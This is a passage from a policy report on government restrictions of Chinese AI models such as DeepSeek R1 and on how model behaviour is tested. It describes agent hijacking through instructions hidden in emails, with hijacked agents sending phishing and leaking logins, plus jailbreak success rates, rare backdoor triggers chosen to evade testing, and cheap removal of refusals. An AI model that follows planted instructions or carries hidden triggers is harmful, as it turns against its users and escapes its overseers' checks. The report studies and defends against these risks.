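The API avoids the app's flaws because the ministry's own software sends the prompts, but the prompts still go to DeepSeek's servers in China. NÚKIB warns that other companies build the API into their products, so people may use DeepSeek without realising it.

On an American cloud, the cloud company runs its own copy of the weights, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the cloud company passes it on. A ministry outside the United States would still depend on a foreign host. With the offline machine, no outsider can see the prompts. But R1 has 671 billion weights and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, so the machine has to be a server with several specialised chips.

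| Where R1 runs | Who sees the prompts | Who can change or withdraw the model | Whose law applies | Which risks of behaviour remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's phone app | DeepSeek, its service partners and potentially the Chinese government | DeepSeek; app stores can remove the app | China's, plus the user's own data protection law, which may be hard to enforce | Everything trained into R1, plus any filter or instruction DeepSeek adds |
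| DeepSeek's API | The same parties, plus any company whose product passes the prompts on | DeepSeek | China's, plus the law of any company in between | The same, though the ministry can add its own checks |
| American cloud | The cloud company and potentially the US government | The cloud company, or the US government by order | American law, plus that of the country where the servers are | Everything trained into R1 that the cloud company hasn't changed, plus any filter it adds |
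| Offline machine | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry's own, plus the terms of R1's licence | Everything trained into R1 that the ministry hasn't changed |

If the ministry runs R1 on an offline machine instead of using the app, DeepSeek no longer receives the prompts, and the ministry can keep its copy for as long as it likes. But R1 will behave much the same. If it tends to write insecure code, the analyst's program may have the same flaw wherever R1 wrote it. Keeping the server offline doesn't prevent the flaw from reaching other systems, because the ministry will probably run the finished program on its ordinary network.

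### The Czech exemption and the Australian ban

The Czech warning of 9 July 2025 explicitly exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if an organisation runs them locally and they can't communicate with DeepSeek's servers. It also exempts security research. The warning covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and API on devices with access to critical infrastructure and other important information systems. Organisations under the country's Cyber Security Act must rate the threat as "High" when they assess their risks.

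This exception fits NÚKIB's reasons for its warning, which are mainly data collection, the app's weak security and China's power over the company. NÚKIB also accuses DeepSeek's products of censorship and of spreading Chinese propaganda, but states that this is not a reason for the warning. If it had been, exempting local models would have been harder to justify, because they may give the same slanted answers.

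The exception is hard to apply because it requires a model's "entire source code" to be public and open to analysis. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data, and nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. On a strict reading, the exception might not cover any DeepSeek model, which can't be what NÚKIB meant.

An organisation also has to make sure that its copy is cut off from the internet. CSIRT-MU, the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, warns in *DeepSeek products pose a risk to university environments* that even a local model can send requests online unless someone blocks them. The weights themselves can't open a connection, but the software that runs them can, and so can an agent with web access. Network rules can block connections from both.

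On 4 February 2025, Australia's federal government issued a broader direction, *Direction 001-2025 on DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services*, which requires its agencies to prevent the use or installation of these products and services and to remove any they find. The official summary makes no exception for local copies. But the stated reasons were that DeepSeek collects extensive data and that a foreign government could demand it (InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*). Neither reason applies to a copy that sends nothing to DeepSeek.

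The state of Victoria followed with its own guideline, *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services*. It covers everything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which could include weights that reach an agency through an American cloud. Taiwan barred its government departments from DeepSeek's service the same month, partly over censorship, according to *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet, 2026). Moving the model to a Taiwanese server would protect the data but might not remove the censorship.

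### How the American rules define DeepSeek

All three American orders cover products and services from DeepSeek and its affiliates, according to Crowell & Moring, but only the civilian order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology. A civilian agency must therefore remove a product that a contractor adapted from R1 and sells under its own name. The Department of War and intelligence orders protect more sensitive systems, but it's less clear whether they cover such a product. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) dates the intelligence order to December 2025, about seven months before the civilian one.

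The civilian order's purchase and removal clauses differ in scope. IBTimes UK points out that the purchase clause names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal clause adds products from other companies. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) describes the purchase ban as covering those products too. The difference may not matter much in practice, since an agency would have to remove any of them it bought.

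The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is a bigger problem because its scope is unclear. It clearly covers an adapted copy of R1. It might also cover a smaller model trained on R1's answers, or even a program written with R1's help. The last reading would make the order almost impossible to enforce, because a finished program may contain no evidence of which chatbot helped write it.

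MeriTalk reports that civilian agencies should monitor network traffic and guard against data leaks until they have removed DeepSeek. Those precautions suit an app that sends data to China, but they wouldn't reveal a flaw in code that an offline model wrote.

Congress has defined the prohibited technology mainly by its developer. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 covers AI from DeepSeek or its owner, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and from companies on certain government lists or subject to foreign influence (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The law firm Freshfields says contractors for defence and intelligence agencies must therefore investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use in that work. Running a model on the contractor's own server does not change its origins or ownership.

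A separate part of the act bans DeepSeek from intelligence systems but allows exceptions for national security and research, with standards for reducing the risk, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Specialists could therefore still study the model under Congress's stricter approach.

A rule based on the developer is easier to check than the exception in the Czech warning, because an inspector needs to know only where a model came from, not how each organisation has set it up.

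### What companies have done with Chinese models

Microsoft treats DeepSeek's app and model weights differently. In January 2025 it made R1 available on Azure, its cloud service, after what it called "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the company didn't allow its employees to use the app. He was worried that data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda would influence the answers. Smith said Microsoft had been able to change the model itself to remove harmful side effects, but he didn't explain what it had changed.

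Hosting R1 on Azure addresses Smith's concern about data. It addresses propaganda only if Microsoft's changes worked, because any slant in the weights would otherwise remain wherever the model runs. Outsiders can't judge whether the changes worked without the test results.

The American search company Perplexity was more open about its changes. In February 2025 it published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 topics that Perplexity said the Chinese government censors. Can Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller version of that model. It generally answered without censorship, but some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position returned when they ran a compressed copy. Organisations often compress a model to fit it on cheaper hardware, so they need to test the copy they will run. The result also suggests further training may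 suppress a behaviour without removing it.

Many companies choose foreign models mainly for their price. American firms use Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 because they cost less than American services and can run locally, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Concern about access has also increased demand. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026 (Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*).

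A customer that rents a Chinese model from another company, rather than running it in-house, must trust the host to run the model it advertises. China's Ministry of State Security has similarly warned Chinese users about unofficial resellers of American models. TechRadar reports that the ministry's concerns include resellers that keep users' data or secretly substitute another model.

Cursor created a new product, Composer 2, by further training a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot rather than just hosting it. Cursor said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2. The additional training makes Composer 2 a substantially different model, but it doesn't establish which of the base model's behaviors remain. The base model's share of the computing work could still account for much of the information stored in Composer 2.

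### What comes with the download

The main risk in a downloaded model comes from whatever the developer trained into the weights, intentionally or not. Other files distributed with the model can also create risks.

Some older file formats for models can run code as soon as a computer opens the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. DeepSeek released R1 in a newer format that stores only the weights, but it also published program files for running the model, and loading software may prompt the user to allow such files to run. A ministry can have programmers read these files or use software from another source, so unsafe code is much easier to deal with than hidden behavior in the weights.

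NÚKIB also raises a concern about unfixed security flaws. Chinese rules from 2021 require technology manufacturers to report security flaws within two days to the industry ministry, which passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security. The rules also bar manufacturers from telling foreign organisations. If DeepSeek found a dangerous flaw in the software it publishes with a model, Chinese intelligence might learn of it before foreign users did. NÚKIB makes the point about technology products in general, and it's unclear how the rules would apply to a flaw in the weights.

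Relying on the developer for later versions is also becoming riskier. DeepSeek said in late 2026 that it might stop publishing the weights of its most capable models in areas such as cybercrime and biological weapons unless it could document a margin of safety. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported this in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

Licence terms are a smaller worry for most public bodies. R1's licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Moonshot's original licence for Kimi K2 was slightly stricter, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A developer can set harsher terms for its next model, and a company that built its business on the old one may have to accept them or switch to another model.

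### Tracing adapted and renamed models

People who say they run DeepSeek on a laptop are usually running one of six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1. DeepSeek made these by training versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The two built on Llama therefore started as American models, were trained on a Chinese model's answers, and carry DeepSeek's name. Anyone writing a rule against Chinese models would have to decide whether the base model, the later training or the name makes a model Chinese.

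Other developers further adapt, compress or combine these models, and may rename the result. A US government report, as relayed by the data site CryptoRank, found more modified models built on Qwen than on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. A contractor may buy a modified model from a company that doesn't know the model's full history. This matters under the American civilian order because a contractor can't report a DeepSeek product it hasn't identified.

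Investigators can sometimes trace a model's origin by comparing its weights with those of the model they suspect it was built on. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was unusually similar to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.927 on its measure. Huawei denied building Pangu on another company's model. Outsiders could make this comparison only because both companies had published their weights. When a company offers its product only through an API, investigators have to rely on accidental clues or the company's own records.

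The House chairmen's proposed AI bill of materials would be useful even to a government that doesn't want a ban, because if researchers find a fault in a base model, everyone running a model derived from it needs to know.

### Exclusion or ordinary software checks

The case for excluding foreign models depends mostly on how people use the output. Insecure code can do more harm than a biased summary that misleads one official, because the code may end up in a system that thousands of people use and stay there after everyone has forgotten which model wrote it. Supporters of exclusion argue that reviewers will miss some flaws, especially if the model's developer has tried to hide them. A government that refuses the model also doesn't have to rely on every agency to configure its servers properly. In the summer of 2026, even specialist testers left internet connections open when they thought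 they had closed them.

Opponents reply that all of this applies to any model. American models also write insecure code, and a careful organisation shouldn't run code from any model without review. An organisation can also scan the files, block network access, limit what an agent may do and test the model on its own work. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music software company Stems Labs, told Dawn that he saw no risk in Chinese models and called the fears more "psychological, emotional than rational". His conclusion goes too far, because his argument is about who receives the data and has little to do with how a model behaves.

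A better argument is that nobody has publicly produced evidence that would justify treating Chinese weights as a special case. The Department of Homeland Security warned of possible malware but relied on research into DeepSeek's phone app. Publishing weights also lets researchers around the world examine them, and a developer caught planting a backdoor would lose customers everywhere. But this protects users only if someone looks for a backdoor and is able to find it. Buyers will usually have to test models themselves. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, according to the Actualno article.

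Ordinary checks therefore seem enough for a customer service assistant that can't reach sensitive systems and whose mistakes are easy to correct. They seem less adequate for an agent that writes code for a power grid. Excluding Chinese models is easier to defend there, although the government would still have to review the replacement's code.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could run R1 and a comparable American open-weight model on identical offline servers and have both write the same programs, including some for named government bodies. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each program could then look for flaws with their usual tools. The case for exclusion would be stronger if R1's programs had more undetected flaws than the American model's, especially in the programs for governments, and the case for ordinary checks would be much stronger if they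 didn't.

The researchers should repeat the comparison with models that other companies have adapted from R1. If further training reliably removes the difference, the civilian order's ban on other companies' products is hard to justify by how the models behave. If the difference survives several rounds of adaptation, tracing becomes essential. Proof that the Chinese government had ordered a developer to alter published weights would support exclusion even if the model had passed every test, because the tests would have missed a deliberate change.

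## Do models from different countries behave differently?

Rules based on who developed a model make more sense if a model's origin predicts its behaviour. The US government published its first test of this in September 2025, when CAISI, its AI testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The DeepSeek models did much worse on security and repeated more of the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Later tests of Chinese models have given more mixed results, and the reasons for the differences matter a good deal to buyers.

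### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's R1, its later update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, 13 of which measured performance.

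CAISI downloads open-weight models from Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It tests closed American models through their developers' APIs. A result from downloaded weights is the right kind of evidence for a ministry that wants to run the model itself, because no filter or hidden instruction on DeepSeek's servers can have caused it. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own service, where the company may add protections. CAISI warns that testing open-weight models through their developers' APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

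CAISI's first security test was for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that an agent reads, so that the agent works for the attacker. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment where it had planted malicious instructions. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

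A buyer can't tell from a ratio like this how often an attack works. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute figure. DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent them in none.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a model answers a request its developer trained it to refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These rates apply only to requests that used the technique, so they don't measure how often the models would help someone who simply asked.

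CAISI asked DeepSeek and American models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, agreed with more of the party's talking points when CAISI questioned it in Chinese than in English, Spanish, or Arabic. For each question, CAISI calculated the percentage of talking points that the answer agreed with, then averaged the results. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi. These figures come from a larger set of questions than the September results, so the two aren't comparable. A score of 26% doesn't mean that 26% of the answers were propaganda, because one answer can agree with some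 talking points and reject others.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Developers have replaced all of these models. CAISI has published results for several newer Chinese ones, but it hasn't reported the same measures each time, so progress is hard to follow.

| Chinese model | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Not reported | Not reported | High in Chinese, low in other languages |
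| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Not reported in May; probably less resistant than GLM-5.2 in July | Not reported in May; answered more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 in July | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | No public attack succeeded | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not reported | Safeguards didn't stop offensive cyber work | Not reported |

The result for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is the clearest sign of improvement. CAISI tried to get each model to carry out four malicious tasks by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. It chose from 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using whichever had worked best on that model in earlier trials. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

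CAISI then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

The second test is still the better guide, because defences against known attacks may fail against new ones. In an earlier exercise with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, designing attacks specifically for that model raised their success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI concluded that testers must adapt their attacks to each system, as a real attacker would.

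GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. CAISI sent it 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building an attack but stated no malicious intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

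DeepSeek doesn't seem to have improved as much. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but complied in 98 to 100% of cases when they attacked its safeguards. They tested it through DeepSeek's own API, so any protections the company adds there didn't stop the attacks.

Moonshot's K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests, was also more capable than GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32% on a standard test of building attacks and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

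The gap in hijacking has therefore narrowed for at least one Chinese developer, but the gap in refusals remains wide for others. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of these models don't cover party narratives, so it's unclear whether that gap has changed since 2025. The evaluations also don't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model in late November 2026 on an index cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

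Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs only a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so better refusals in GLM-5.2 would slow a determined criminal only slightly. Better resistance to hijacking will usually still be there when a ministry runs the model, because an honest user has no reason to remove it.

### The hijacking competition

American models can also be hijacked if enough people try. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models. They made over 250,000 attempts on agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and at least one attack succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

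Each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts, so judging it by whether it ever failed is a strict standard. For a buyer, the more useful findings are that some models failed far more often than others and that more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Some attacks worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

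An agency therefore can't make an agent safe just by choosing an American model. If the agent reads email from strangers, the agency has to limit what the agent can do after a successful attack, whichever model it runs. The choice of model still affects how often attacks succeed.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The chatbot tests had missed this. The House chairmen based their warning about code from Chinese models on this research.

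The researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 settings, such as who the program was for. They ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests in total, and scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. The settings had nothing to do with the programming, so they shouldn't have affected the code's security.

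R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of tests when the prompt didn't contain the sensitive words. When R1 was told it was working on an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly worse code.

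CrowdStrike's headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is relative to the starting rate and doesn't mean that half the programs were vulnerable. In the Tibet result, the rate rose by about eight percentage points, to 27.2%. Each setting had 250 runs, so that is 68 vulnerable programs, roughly 20 more than the usual rate would produce.

The effect is probably real, though moderate. A few of the 121 settings would probably look significant by chance, but those few would be unlikely to be the ones involving Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The study covers one model from January 2025, and CrowdStrike sells security products, so an independent repetition with newer models would be valuable.

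R1 also often refused to write programs for Falun Gong at all, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike gave this behavior the dramatic name "killswitch" (Technology Decisions, *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*). VentureBeat takes the results as evidence that the censorship is in the model's weights rather than in an outside filter. If so, running the model on a different host wouldn't remove it.

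CrowdStrike's explanation was that training R1 to favour the party's positions may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike didn't claim that anyone had ordered DeepSeek to sabotage code for Tibetans. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow subject can make it behave badly elsewhere. Lawfare considers the concern justified for Chinese models, but notes CrowdStrike's warning that other models may have their own biases and trigger words.

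### State direction, censorship and weak safety work

A Chinese model might behave differently because the government wants it to, because censorship has unintended side effects, or because its developer did less work on safety. The evidence points to different causes for different behaviours.

State direction best explains much of the political content, since Chinese regulations openly require it. DeepSeek seems to have become stricter. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that R1-0528, an update to R1, gave a satisfactory answer to only one question (2%) in one set and evaded most of the rest. Earlier DeepSeek models had been less evasive. Between the two releases, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the Chinese premier and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping. These meetings may have increased the pressure on the company, but they don't prove that anyone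 gave it a specific order, and the existing regulations could explain the change.

In *Inside the Black Box* (2026), researchers at Stanford and Princeton looked for deliberate intervention by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 political questions, more than 100 times each. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate was 22%, while no American model exceeded 10%. The Chinese models also censored answers in English, which the researchers took as a sign that developers had intervened and that gaps in the training data weren't the only cause.

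But training data seems to be part of the cause. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Beijing doesn't direct OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies train models on Chinese text, and the Chinese government censors much of what people publish in Chinese. To measure how much Chinese developers add to this effect, researchers should compare Chinese and American models in the same language.

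CEPA reports that in another test, DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine largely accurately in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims. The test had only seven questions, but Russian sources in the training data seem a more likely explanation than an order from Beijing to mislead only people who write in Russian.

Studies disagree about how much language matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, showed almost identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, also found failures in both English and Mandarin. The results may differ because these researchers tested the public chatbots, while CAISI ran Kimi's weights on its own servers. A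 company can filter its chatbot in every language, whereas a behavior learned in training may be stronger in one language. The studies also used different questions, which could explain some of the disagreement.

Censorship can produce results that don't help the government. When researchers asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries, some Chinese models repeated China's official positions and sometimes left out the other country entirely. CEIAS found that Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. It's hard to see why an official would want a question about another country's minorities answered this way. The insecure code for Tibet is probably a similar side effect, although someone who wanted to hide sabotage might choose a flaw that looked accidental.

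Weaker safety work is the most convincing explanation for vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaking. A model that anyone can hijack is as dangerous to a Chinese company as to an American one, so the Chinese government would gain little from asking for one. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is also evidence against state direction here, because it resists hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models even though both companies are subject to the same laws.

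American models can have poor safeguards too. In January 2025, Cisco reported that jailbreaks worked every time on R1 and 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They worked only 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview. In that test, the difference between the two American models was much larger than the difference between R1 and Llama.

Newer models from many developers still respond poorly to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Working with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), Scale AI tested roughly 30 leading models on 600 ambiguous chemistry questions. The models usually answered even when they identified that the information could help someone do harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

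Published records don't show how much safety testing Chinese developers do. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for few Chinese models, and for only nine by the day of release, but it warned that a missing result doesn't mean that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek says it tests its models for safety and deliberately attacks them to find weaknesses, but outsiders can't check how well it does this without seeing the results.

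### Huawei and the choice of remedy

In 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre began inspecting Huawei's products for British telephone networks. A board that included GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, later oversaw its work. In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence (Skadden, 2019), but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

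The equipment was still unsafe. According to DW, the board found that a range of attackers could exploit the defects and that Huawei had made "no material progress" on the previous year's problems. A Chinese spy who finds a flaw can use it even if nobody planted it, and so can a Russian spy or a criminal.

The diagnosis did affect what Britain asked for. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board required sustained evidence of better engineering, which the evaluation centre and the National Cyber Security Centre would verify. Huawei had already announced a programme to improve its engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei making no progress on addressing security concerns*. Such a programme makes sense if the problem is poor engineering, but it would not help if the Chinese government were ordering Huawei to leave security holes, because more skilled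 engineers could hide them better.

Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020 anyway. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut the company off from established chip suppliers, and British officials doubted they could assess the replacements. So a government may have good reason to exclude a supplier even if it never finds sabotage.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. If DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack because of weak safety work, a government can set a minimum standard and refuse any model that falls below it, including an American one. It can readmit DeepSeek when a new version passes. Just Security has published a proposal for such standards, covering jailbreaks, hijacking and ideological alignment with an adversary. The proposal predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That may be right for the whole set of tests, but GLM-5.2's results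 suggest that it's too pessimistic about hijacking.

Side effects of censorship are harder to correct. A company can review the code R1 writes and test prompts that contain sensitive names, but it might not think of every subject that causes problems. Retraining may not be enough either. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. For a tool that summarises foreign news or advises diplomats, choosing another base model may be cheaper than correcting a Chinese one.

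If the state is directing a model's behaviour, passing a test is much less reassuring, because the government could ask for behaviour that testers are unlikely to find. Excluding the model from sensitive work is then reasonable. None of the tests described here proves that a state has directed how models behave on hijacking or insecure code.

### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

Huawei complained in 2019 that the British centre tested only Huawei's products, so nobody could tell whether its competitors' were any better. The point was fair, even though Huawei had an interest in making it. CAISI included American models for comparison, but its choice of models and questions has weaknesses too.

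Most of the American models in the 2025 evaluation were closed, while all the Chinese ones had open weights. In CAISI's later security tests, the closed American models kept the extra filters that their developers provide, and the Chinese models had none added. This fairly compares what customers get if they use an American API or run a Chinese model themselves, but it's a poor test of whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because the filters may account for part of the difference. Comparing open-weight models from both countries on the same servers would be a better test of training. Adding models from France or another third country would help show whether the problem is specific to Chinese development.

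In 2025, CAISI matched models by performance rather than size, according to iHLS. That is defensible because a buyer usually cares how well a model does the job, not how many weights it has.

The presentation of the DeepSeek evaluation encouraged suspicion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to argue against relying on foreign systems. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase. Because the secretary who oversees the agency had already decided that American models should win, the agency needs to show that it didn't choose tests to produce that result.

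CAISI has since given a partial answer in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of selecting them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's figures put it about two months behind. The estimates differ partly because CAISI used some private tests, which developers can't have trained on.

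CAISI has also published findings that don't suit Lutnick's argument. In 2025 it concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. Its hijacking result for GLM-5.2 was favourable too. These findings are reasons to take its measurements seriously, even if you distrust the politicians who announce them.

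The narrative questions are a harder problem, because the commitment for V4 Pro covered only tests of ability. CAISI asked about Chinese history and politics and counted the Chinese Communist Party's claims in the answers. This can show that DeepSeek repeats more of those claims than GPT-5 does, but not that GPT-5 is neutral about the United States. Deciding what is misleading can also involve a political judgement. Lin and Sadeghi, for example, classed the statement that Taiwan is part of China as false, although governments dispute Taiwan's status. It's easier to judge an answer that denies a documented event.

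An American agency worried about Chinese influence can reasonably ask models only about Chinese claims. An Indian or Brazilian ministry would also need to ask about American claims, preferably with people from neither China nor the United States writing and grading both sets of questions.

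## Can testing find behaviour that a developer has hidden?

If tests could find everything a developer had planted in a model, a ministry could judge the model without considering who made it. A Chinese model that passed the tests would be as safe to run as an American one. But if tests can miss planted behaviour, a good result leaves some doubt, and the ministry's judgement of how the model will behave depends partly on how much it trusts the developer that controlled the training.

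The House chairmen applied this reasoning to China when they warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how models behave. It holds equally for an American developer, whose staff or chief executive might also want to hide something. Better tests therefore reduce how much a buyer has to trust the developer.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A model with a backdoor gets normal scores on benchmarks and safety tests unless the tests happen to include its trigger, which might be a phrase, a topic or a pattern in an image. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour a developer has hidden in a language model can survive later safety training.

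If a trigger appears by chance in one of every million prompts, testers who send *n* random prompts have a 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ chance of including it at least once. For 10,000 prompts, that chance is about 1%. Testers would need about three million prompts to raise it to 95%.

A careful saboteur would pick a much rarer trigger, such as a particular three-word sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion of these, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. The saboteur already knows the sequence and can put it in a document that the model will read.

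Testers also have to recognise the behaviour when they see it. They would easily notice an insult, but could miss a subtle security flaw in one program among thousands. Specialists therefore look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself, or try to work out the trigger from its responses.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop such methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that organisations often buy or download models without seeing how they were trained. The programme therefore concentrated on finding backdoors, which it called trojans, in finished models. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing them.

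NIST and its partners ran the programme as a series of challenges. They trained 19,264 models in total, about half of which contained backdoors. In each round, the research teams received some models labelled as clean or backdoored and wrote software to tell them apart. NIST then ran the software on models the teams had never seen, on machines with no internet connection. Later rounds provided fewer examples, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

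The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are faint. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

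The table gives the best trigger inversion score in each of 17 rounds. The score is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen model with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Detecting objects in images | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
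| Smaller language models, for tasks such as answering questions | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents navigating a simulated grid | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

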